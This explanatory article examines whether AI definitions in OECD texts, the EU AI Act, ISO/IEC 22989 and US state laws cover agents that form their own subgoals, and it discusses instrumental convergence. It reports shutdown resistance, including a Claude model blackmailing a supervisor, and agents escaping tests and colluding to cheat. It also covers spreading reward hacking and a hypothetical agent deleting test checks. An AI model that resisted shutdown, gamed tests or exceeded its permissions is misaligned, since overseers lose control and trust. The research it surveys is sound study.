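# Whether definitions of AI built on human-given objectives cover agents that form their own subgoals

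## What definitions of AI say about objectives and who sets them

Most definitions of artificial intelligence (AI) now used in laws and technical standards refer to objectives. They usually describe an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs for an objective. These outputs may be predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter's objective is to separate unwanted mail from wanted mail, and a chess program's is to win the game.

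Several influential definitions from 2018 to 2022 specified that humans set the objective. Some later definitions dropped this specification and others kept it. Meanwhile, companies began to sell AI systems that work for hours without supervision and split a large assignment into many smaller aims that no human wrote down. This raises the question of whether a definition built on human-given objectives still covers such a system and, if so, whether it describes the system correctly.

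### Basic terms and an example

A model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs. In most current systems it is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. In the simplest case, a program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers begin training a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having it predict the next word across a huge body of text.

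Reinforcement learning is a different method, which developers often apply afterwards. The system acts, and a scoring rule gives the result a score, called the reward. When the reward is high, the training program changes the weights so that similar behaviour becomes more likely. The reward is only a number that the training program uses to change the model, not a prize the model gets or an order it reads. A model in use does not have to contain a copy of the scoring rule.

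An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools, without a person approving each step. A plain chatbot gives an answer and waits. In an agent, the model produces an action, such as a web search or a computer command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is done or some limit stops it.

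Suppose a developer finds that eleven of her program's tests fail. (A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result.) She tells a coding agent to get the failing tests to pass and goes home. Overnight, the agent runs the tests and reads the error messages. Most of the failures come from an outdated library, so it installs a newer one and then repairs something else that the change breaks. It writes a small script to reproduce one of the remaining bugs and starts a second agent to search the documentation for a setting. By morning, all the tests pass.

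The developer wrote down one objective. The system also worked towards installing the library, reproducing the bug and finding the setting, each for a few minutes or an hour. No human chose these subgoals, which are states that a system works towards on the way to something else.

### From "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit"

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of outside advisers to the European Commission, wrote in *A definition of AI* (2018) that current AI systems are goal-directed, meaning that a human specifies a goal and the system uses some technique to achieve it. The group said that these systems "do not define their own goals," though some, especially those that use machine learning, have more freedom in choosing the path to the given goal.

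Under this definition, the coding agent's goal is to pass the tests, which the developer set, and the new library and the second agent are part of the path to that goal. But the group limited its claim to the systems of 2018, and it listed a machine's ability "to define its own purpose" among the open challenges on the way to general AI. It also used "goal" less consistently than its summary suggests, to cover both what a person requests and what training optimises. In its account of reinforcement learning, the system's goal is to maximise the reward it receives over time, which may have little to do with what a user later asks for.

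The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles a few months later, in May 2019. They defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and traced most legal and standards definitions back to the OECD's texts. Those texts draw heavily on a university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

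The OECD's member countries revised the definition in 2023, and the OECD Council adopted the new text on 8 November. One aim of the edits, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, was to clarify that a system's objectives "may be explicit or implicit". A marked-up comparison in *What is AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, shows that the countries struck out "a given set of human-defined", so that the definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". They also replaced the statement that a system makes predictions with one that it infers how to generate outputs, and added that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment.

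One practical reason to revise the old wording was that AI systems had begun to help train other AI systems. An expert comment in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* gives the example of Constitutional AI, a method in which humans write general principles and a model uses them to steer the training of another model. The commentator says that principles are more abstract than objectives, and that the explicit-or-implicit wording seems to accommodate this.

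With the deletion, the countries gave up the requirement that a human define the objective, but they did not concede that machines set their own goals. In the explanatory memorandum that accompanies the new text, the OECD maintains that objectives always trace back to some human who started the development process. That person can be the remote origin of an objective without having defined it.

### Which wording is in force

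The European Union adopted the new version. Article 3(1) of its AI Act covers a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) quote the article in full. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had contained "human-defined objectives", so the phrase was removed during the negotiations. The final definition has applied since 2 February 2025.

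United States federal law still defines artificial intelligence almost word for word as the OECD did in 2019. Title 15, section 9401 of the U.S. Code (2024) refers to "a given set of human-defined objectives", and a copy of the Code from August 2026 has the same phrase. The section defines the term only for its own chapter, which deals with federal research programmes and an advisory committee. It does not by itself determine which companies have to do what.

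Newer state laws follow the revision. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, refers to explicit or implicit objectives in its definition of an AI model. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the state's counterpart, the RAISE Act, into line with California's law. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, defines an AI model as an engineered or machine-based system that can infer how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives".

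Colorado took a different approach in the law its governor signed on 14 May 2026 to repeal and replace the state's AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law governs automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the company x.AI delays it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a shift of focus from "artificial intelligence" to "automated decision-making technology". A company's duties under the new law depend mainly on how its tool affects people's applications and claims.

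As of December 2026, the statutes that put duties on AI companies in the EU and California use the explicit-or-implicit wording, and New York will follow within weeks. The human-defined wording remains in a US federal statute on research policy and in the main international vocabulary for AI.

### The international standard

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is an international standard that defines AI terms. European standards bodies have adopted it, and the European Commission cites its definition of inference when interpreting the AI Act. Three of its entries on objectives are hard to reconcile.

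- An *AI system* is an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives".
- An *AI agent* is something automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts "to achieve its goals".
- *Autonomy* belongs to a system that can change its own "intended domain of use or goal" when nobody outside it intervenes, controls it or oversees it.

Under the definition of an AI system, the coding agent serves the developer's objective. Under the definition of an AI agent, it acts for its own goals, in whatever sense an agent can have goals of its own. If it is autonomous, it can change its goal, and then it is unclear whether the objectives it serves are still human-defined.

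"Its goals" may just mean the goals somebody assigned to the system, which would remove most of the conflict. The drafters support this reading in the standard's introduction, where they state that they do not intend to anthropomorphise AI systems. The note to the AI system entry also refers to varying levels of *automation*, where the OECD and the EU write *autonomy*. Automation in the ISO/IEC sense only requires that a system function without human intervention under specified conditions, and another entry, *heteronomy*, covers systems that operate under outside control. So the drafters may have thought of ordinary AI systems as automated and heteronomous, and reserved "autonomy" for a stronger property that few or no systems had in 2022.

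Under this reading, a system that can modify its goal no longer clearly fits the entry for AI systems. Either the human-defined objective it started with still counts, or the system stops being an "AI system" when it becomes autonomous, which nobody can have wanted from a standard on AI. The autonomy entry also has no note on whether a subgoal counts as a "goal". The coding agent modified its goal several times before midnight if subgoals count, but never did if only the final assignment counts.

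The AI Act and the ISO/IEC vocabulary use "autonomy" differently. The Commission interprets the term in the Act as some degree of independence from human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in the input can qualify, as long as it produces the output without a human controlling or exactly specifying it. An engineer using the ISO/IEC definition and a lawyer using the Act's can therefore disagree about whether the coding agent is autonomous, even if they agree about everything it does.

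Revisions so far have not addressed the problem. SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a corrected version from December 2025, repeats the entries for AI agent and AI system unchanged. A draft amendment on generative AI, which SIST (2025) released for public comment, adds entries for terms such as "AI model", "foundation model" and "prompt". It defines a generative AI system as a kind of AI system, so the phrase about human-defined objectives would also apply to chatbots and coding agents. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for the amendment, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), gives March 2027 as the publication date. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, but the project entry in DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* gives only its title and dates.

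### Four kinds of objective

The OECD's memorandum makes the broad term "implicit objectives" more precise by sorting objectives into four categories, which may overlap within one system. The OECD post lists the categories with examples.

Some objectives are *explicit and human-defined*, meaning that the developer encodes them directly. One way to do this is with an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. Game-playing programs, simple classifiers and reinforcement learning systems have objectives of this kind.

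An objective can be *implicit in rules and policies*. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights. The designer knows that the rule is meant to obey the law and avoid accidents, but neither aim appears anywhere in the system.

An objective can be *implicit in training data*. A developer who trains a language model to imitate human writing does not program in the writers' purposes. The model picks up whatever regularities the text contains. The OECD says that in such cases the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".

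An objective can also be *not fully known in advance*, as when a system learns what its users want by interacting with them. The OECD's example is a recommender system that gradually narrows down its model of each person's preferences.

A commercial coding agent probably combines all four. Its developers may have trained it with a reward for passing tests. The company that deploys it may have added a rule against touching the live database to protect customers, without mentioning them in the rule. The underlying model learned from code shaped by programmers' deadlines and habits. The agent may also adjust to what the programmer using it tends to accept or send back.

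The objective of installing the library arose that evening from the instruction and an error message, and the four categories do not cover it. Nobody encoded it, it does not follow from a rule, and it was not in the training data, although the training data made it a likely move. In its discussion of autonomy, next to the claim about human origins, the OECD grants that some AI systems can develop "implicit sub-objectives" and sometimes "set objectives for other systems", as the first agent did for the second when it had it search the documentation. But the OECD does not make sub-objectives a fifth category or explain how they relate to the other four, and they do not appear in the definition itself.

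### Objective and intended purpose

The European Commission guidelines of July 2025, which do not bind the courts, discuss the same phrase in two paragraphs. Paragraph 24 defines explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly, such as optimising a cost function or a cumulative reward. It defines implicit objectives as goals that nobody states but that an observer may deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The Commission writes that these can arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

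This goes further than the OECD's categories. If behaviour can be evidence of an objective, a system can have an objective that no developer intended and no document records. And if an objective can come from interaction with the environment, it may not exist until the system is in use. The coding agent's library upgrade seems to fit that description well, though the Commission does not discuss agents or subgoals at this point, and a court might read "goals" more narrowly.

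Paragraph 25 then distinguishes a system's objectives from its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use for which the provider intends the system. A recital in the Act (one of the introductory paragraphs that explain it) allows the two to differ. The Commission describes the objectives as internal to the system, concerning the tasks it performs and their results, and the intended purpose as external, concerning the setting in which people are to use the system and how they are to operate it. For example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Fulfilling that purpose depends partly on achieving the objective, but also on suitable documents, instructions for the staff and a sensible place in the department's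 workflow.

The coding agent's intended purpose also differs from its objective. Its provider intends it to maintain business software under a developer's direction, but its objective on the night in question is to make eleven tests pass. Suppose it had done this by deleting the checks inside the tests, so that they could no longer fail. The software would be as broken as before. The provider's statement of intended purpose would still be true, because it describes only what the provider intends, so nobody could learn from it what the agent had been working towards.

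The guidelines therefore allow for what a system does to differ considerably from what its provider intends. They do not give a method for inferring an implicit objective from behaviour, which is hard even for researchers with full access to a model.

### The OECD's paper on agents

None of these texts dealt with agents at any length. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper dated 13 February 2026, collects existing definitions of AI agents and maps them onto the elements of the 2023 definition. According to the trade publication PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources in the comparison mention objectives and outputs, while only four mention data or input.

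The paper separates two terms that people often use interchangeably. AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. According to the OECD's summary in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that can break a task down, delegate the parts and keep working over long periods with little supervision. By this usage, the developer began the evening with an AI agent and had a small agentic system once that agent started a helper. Setting objectives for other systems, which the memorandum mentioned in passing, is a normal feature of agentic AI under this definition.

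The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. PPC Land reports that it defines autonomy as the capacity to act without direct human involvement, with four levels ranging from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act entirely on their own. Agency involves the capacity to formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically, which a thermostat lacks even though it runs by itself.

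This adds to the 2023 text by treating goal formulation as a separate property, which a system may have or lack at any level of autonomy. "Independent" is still ambiguous, though. A system might work out its own subgoals to pursue an objective it was given, as the coding agent routinely does, or it might adopt an objective that serves nothing it was given. Only the second sense would contradict what the expert group wrote in 2018. The OECD used the paper to relate agents to its definition and did not change the definition.

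### Whether a law applies, and whether its words fit

People who argue about these definitions often confuse the question of whether a law applies to a system with the question of whether the law's word "objective" describes what the system pursues.

Both wordings cover the coding agent. The EU's accepts any explicit or implicit objective, and it is hard to think of a working AI system that has none. (The guidelines do exclude some software, such as programs that only execute rules written entirely by people, but they do so because such programs do not infer, regardless of their objectives.) The older wording covers the agent because the developer's instruction is a human-defined objective and the agent produced its outputs for it. It does not require a human to define every step in between, so a company would have a weak case if it argued that its agent's self-made subgoals put it outside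 a statute with this wording. The wording could exclude only a system that serves no human-defined objective, and people dispute whether such a system can exist.

A legal definition can cover a system even when the system's stated objectives don't fully describe what it pursues. The law still applies to the agent that deletes the checks, for example. But an inspector who looked up its objective would find "get the failing tests to pass" in the instruction and "maintain business software" in the provider's documents. Neither would tell the inspector that the agent pursues passing results by any available means. A description of a system's objective can also go out of date. The OECD warns that when a system keeps adapting after deployment, assurances about its performance and safety at the time of deployment may no longer hold.

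The OECD says its definition deliberately leaves aside liability and responsibility, which it says ultimately rest with humans. Colorado's lawmakers have tied duties to a tool's influence on decisions about consumers, which an inspector can often establish without knowing what the tool is working towards. Legislators can thus settle whether a law applies through their choice of words. Finding out what the coding agent pursues requires examining how it forms its aims while it works and how its training has shaped it.

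## Subgoals an agent forms while carrying out a task

When the coding agent installed a newer library, it also broke another part of the program. It caused both events but aimed only at the installation. An inspector listing an agent's subgoals for a safety review or a court needs a way to distinguish them from side effects.

### When an outcome is a means

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention. Under it, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were certain to cause the same outcome.

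In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he foresaw that the fire would destroy it.

The formal version compares two policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ a policy it could have followed instead, and U its utility, a number for how well things go by the agent's own standard. E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might bring. The agent intends outcome X if, for some π′,

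E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with X fixed as it would be under π]

The inequality means that once X is guaranteed, the agent loses nothing by switching to the other policy. X may be a set of outcomes, since an agent can have several reasons at once. To exclude side effects, the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy the inequality.

Both ends and means pass this test, but they can be told apart by what they lead to. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. A means lies partway along such a path and matters only because of what comes after it. An agent therefore aims at X as a means, or has X as an *instrumental goal*, if it would stop working towards X both if X were going to happen anyway and if X no longer made a difference to the agent's end.

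Installing the newer library fits this description. The coding agent would have had no reason to install it if a colleague had scheduled the same upgrade for that evening, or if the failing tests had not used the library. The damage to the other part of the program was a side effect, because the agent would have installed the library even if that part had been about to break anyway.

The repair of that part is more informative. If the damage stopped some of the eleven tests from passing, the repair was another step towards passing them. But if the agent fixed something that had no effect on the tests, it had a goal besides passing them.

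The definition depends on the agent's picture of the world and on its utility, and nobody can read either directly from a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always responds optimally when an outcome is fixed and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

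Researchers tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana" and told it that the user would only do so after saying "monkey". The model wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, and it hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Nobody had told GPT-4 to pursue "monkey" as a separate goal, and it dropped that goal and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

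The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the text with explosives until the user mentioned one, or that the added sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed can affect it in other ways, and an observer has to rule these out before drawing conclusions about its goals.

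### How one instruction becomes many subgoals

In an agent built on a language model, subgoals usually arise through text. The coding agent's evening might have gone like this:

1. The model receives the developer's instruction, the provider's standing rules and a list of tools. It outputs a short plan: run the tests, sort the failures by cause, fix one cause at a time.
2. The surrounding software adds the plan to the model's input, so every later output depends on it.
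3. The model outputs a command to run the tests. The software executes it and adds the error messages to the input.
4. Most of the messages mention the same outdated library, and the model outputs a command to install a newer one. Until now, neither the developer nor the agent had written anything about a library.
5. The new version breaks something else. This produces a new error message, and the model outputs a repair.
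6. Once the messages no longer mention the library, the model's outputs turn to the remaining failures.

The agent writes some of these subgoals down, for example as lines of its plan, and an inspector could find them in its log. Others can only be inferred from the commands it chooses.

Lawyers who write about agents treat forming subgoals as normal behaviour. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a system that breaks a high-level goal into sub-tasks, decides their order, evaluates the results of its actions, and may then retry, change its approach or escalate. They conclude that such a system satisfies every element of the AI Act's definition. But the ISO/IEC vocabulary describes autonomy as a system changing its *goals* without outside control, and they consider such a system science fiction.

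*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes goal autonomy from solution autonomy. Goal autonomy is the freedom to decide what to achieve, and only the human user has it. The user grants the agent solution autonomy, which is the freedom to decide how to achieve that goal.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI agents already pursue goals of their own, which are not identical to those of their makers or users. An agent works from its own understanding of a task, develops subgoals along the way, and makes countless decisions that no human "conceives of, reviews, or ratifies".

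This disagreement is partly about words. Everyone involved accepts that agents choose intermediate aims, but Arbel and colleagues call these aims goals, while Reed and colleagues would call them parts of a solution. The distinction also depends on whose perspective one takes, since passing the tests is a means to working software for the developer but may be the final goal for the agent.

Solution autonomy also covers a wide range of behavior, including solutions the developer would reject, such as passing the tests by deleting the checks inside them. An agent that does this is still carrying out its original assignment. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions can be unexpected and that it might even break free of constraints that hinder its goal. So knowing that a human set the goal doesn't help much in predicting which subgoals the agent will form.

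### When a machine writes the assignment

Later in the evening, the coding agent started a helper to search the documentation for a setting. It wrote a short assignment, and the surrounding software started another copy of the model, or a different model, and placed the assignment where a user's instruction would normally go. The helper's explicit objective is therefore text that a machine wrote, and the developer may never see it.

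Delegation can separate a subgoal from the reason for it. Finding the setting is an instrumental goal for the coding agent, but it is the helper's whole task. If the coding agent fixes the bug some other way, it no longer needs the setting. The helper's input contains nothing about the bug, so it keeps searching until it finishes or something stops it.

Restrictions can get lost in the same way. The provider's rule against touching the live database is in the coding agent's input, but it reaches the helper only if the coding agent passes it on or the provider has built the system to send it to every helper.

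Chains of this kind can become long. Arbel and colleagues mention that Kimi K2.5's developer advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents. In their fictional story set in 2030, a user accepts an offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The user's agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The main agents insist that they stayed within the user's parameters, and several helpers no longer exist.

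The story is about identifying the AI that committed the offence, but it also shows how far removed a human can be from whatever directly sets an objective. The user approved one sentence, and some machine further down the chain set the objective that led to the offence. Defenders and critics of the OECD's claim about human origins disagree about whether the user still counts as the source of that objective.

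### Subgoals that suit many different goals

Some subgoals, such as installing a library, are useful for very few tasks, but others are useful for almost all of them. An agent that repairs software, translates a novel or books flights needs computing time and access to its tools, and it has to keep running until it finishes.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro turned this observation into a general argument in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it, any efficient goal-directed system would develop drives to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these drives in. Being switched off, for example, would stop a system from making further progress towards almost any goal.

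The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He wrote that certain instrumental goals help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

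Ward and colleagues apply their test to a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. It would not resist if nobody could switch it off, just as it would not buy beans if there were already some in the cupboard. Staying in operation is therefore a means of getting coffee, and the robot can pursue it without fearing death.

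If the thesis is right, some subgoals are predictable even when the agent's task is unknown. A provider could then expect an agent to seek resources even if the provider had neither specified this nor seen it in testing. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) goes further in its subtitle, treating such subgoals as structural features to manage rather than failures to eliminate.

### A counting argument

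Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent must choose once between going left and going right. If it goes left, it can then pick any of three end states, A, B or C. If it goes right, it ends up in D. We don't know the rewards of the four states, only that they are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going left is the best choice with probability 3/4. With 99 states on the left and one on the right, the probability would be 99/100.

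Now suppose D is the state of being shut down. For most ways of assigning rewards, the agent's best choice is to avoid shutdown, even though nobody has given it a reward for survival. This is because shutdown is a single option, while avoiding it leaves several open.

The actual theorem does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. A fixed set of rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be distributed over A, B, C and D in 24 ways. The 9 lands on D in six of them and on the left in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for Markov decision processes, which are models with a list of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. If the possibilities opened up by one choice include a relabelled copy of those opened up by another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

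They also define power. In the notation of Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the power of an agent in state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to collect future reward across those reward functions. For most reward functions, states that leave more options open have more power.

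Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that "tend to" in the title of the earlier paper means that an action is optimal for most reward functions. This does not cover how often training produces each reward function, or whether trained systems act optimally. A later chapter extends the theory to learned behaviour.

### Objections to convergence

Thorstad argues that the thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals with the claim that agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents with several goals often pass up something useful. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power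 to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad also objects to the counting. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. Thorstad calls this network Dreamland. If we replaced D with ten such states in the small example, going right would be best in ten cases out of thirteen.

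If the counting argument predicts behaviour, most agents will walk into Dreamland, which gives us an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat ten near-identical states as one, we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and the original argument is no longer convincing either. Thorstad adds that an agent maximises the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from facts about rearranged versions of those values.

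A defender can answer that the rearrangements stand for our ignorance. We do not know what goals a future agent will have, so we ask what most possible agents would do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops this idea with a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured. Tarsney says one situation gives more power than another if it offers every possibility the other does and more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, as they might with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

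The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a different result on survival. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards keeping those desires and keeping its choices open, but not guaranteed to do either. Gallow would not give better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival.

Tarsney counts survival as a convergent goal under the simplifying assumption that a living agent could always get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival only adds options. In practice, staying in operation usually means giving something up, and Tarsney concedes that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

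Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power predicts what random agents will choose. If there are four possible outcomes, an agent might have to choose between excluding one, which leaves the other three equally likely, and boosting one to a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should exclude that one, because it then succeeds for certain, compared with a 5/6 chance if it boosts. An agent that cares about only one outcome should boost it, for a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We therefore cannot say which option gives an agent more power without knowing which kind of agent it is.

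Tarsney thinks the convergence results are most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power is useful for almost any goal. The results may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world where many parties limit each other's power.

These objections considerably weaken the argument for catastrophe. They matter less for the question of what an AI system's objectives are, which arises as long as agents sometimes pursue access, resources or continued operation without being told to. Developers do not choose goals at random, so the theorems cannot establish even this for actual products, and researchers have to observe what agents do.

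### Tests with a threat of shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the scenario in 2025 and examined it in a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional company emails, from which the model could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

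No one had asked the model to blackmail the supervisor. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the blackmail was a means to preventing the shutdown if the model would not have done it had the shutdown already been called off. It is harder to tell whether the model pursued continued operation as a means to some task or for its own sake. To find out, researchers would have to vary whether the shutdown threatened the task. Because Anthropic built the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious move, the result shows that a model can form such a subgoal, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary office.

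Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more systematic test, published in 2026, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems and to fetch each new problem with a command. Partway through, the models were told that the next use of this command would trigger a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and x.AI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

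When the researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they made clear that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that the shutdown had priority over literally everything else. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be difficult to remove.

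Thorstad interprets the same numbers differently. The models had a task, and nobody had given them a reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The resistance that persisted came largely from one of the thirteen models, in one kind of task where no serious harm was possible.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also found in 2025 that clearer instructions made a large difference. In their version, resistance disappeared when they told three leading models how to comply, which was to continue requesting the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

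This last result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, because a system that valued its own survival should resist more when it learns that the shutdown is permanent. The result fits much better with the models trying to finish the maths problems and treating the shutdown as an obstacle until someone made clear that it was part of what the user wanted.

Even on this reading, the models had a subgoal. Those that sidestepped the script were working to keep running without being instructed to. They dropped this aim when it no longer served the assignment as they now understood it, as one would expect of an instrumental goal. Both sides of the dispute can accept this. Thorstad expects critics to grant that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and denies only that this supports predictions about catastrophes.

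### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had acted outside a test in ways nobody had asked for. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a group of models questions that measure cybersecurity skills, and the models began to collude on how to cheat instead of answering them. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks.

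ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure about its own models on 31 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) described further cases that OpenAI and the UK's AI safety lab made public on a single day in August, including one agent that had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the British evaluation found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

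No one had set these up as experiments to reveal which outcomes the agents would have given up under other conditions. For OpenAI's question set, though, the simplest explanation is that the models cheated to get a good result. If so, they would have stopped colluding once they had the correct answers another way.

A human had set the objective in that case. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could answer the questions. The models pursued a closely related goal, a high score, but they did so by colluding, which made the score worthless. An inspector who read only the assignment would not have learned about the collusion.

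### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up a subgoal from other agents without instruction from them. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid preregistered the experiments, publishing the plan in advance.

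Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty and would reject a correct program. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, although the instructions explicitly forbade this.

Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence, given only to the teams, saying that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when they received that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

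The record had an even larger effect once it was no longer empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied cheats even when the cheats were marked as rejected. In one experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

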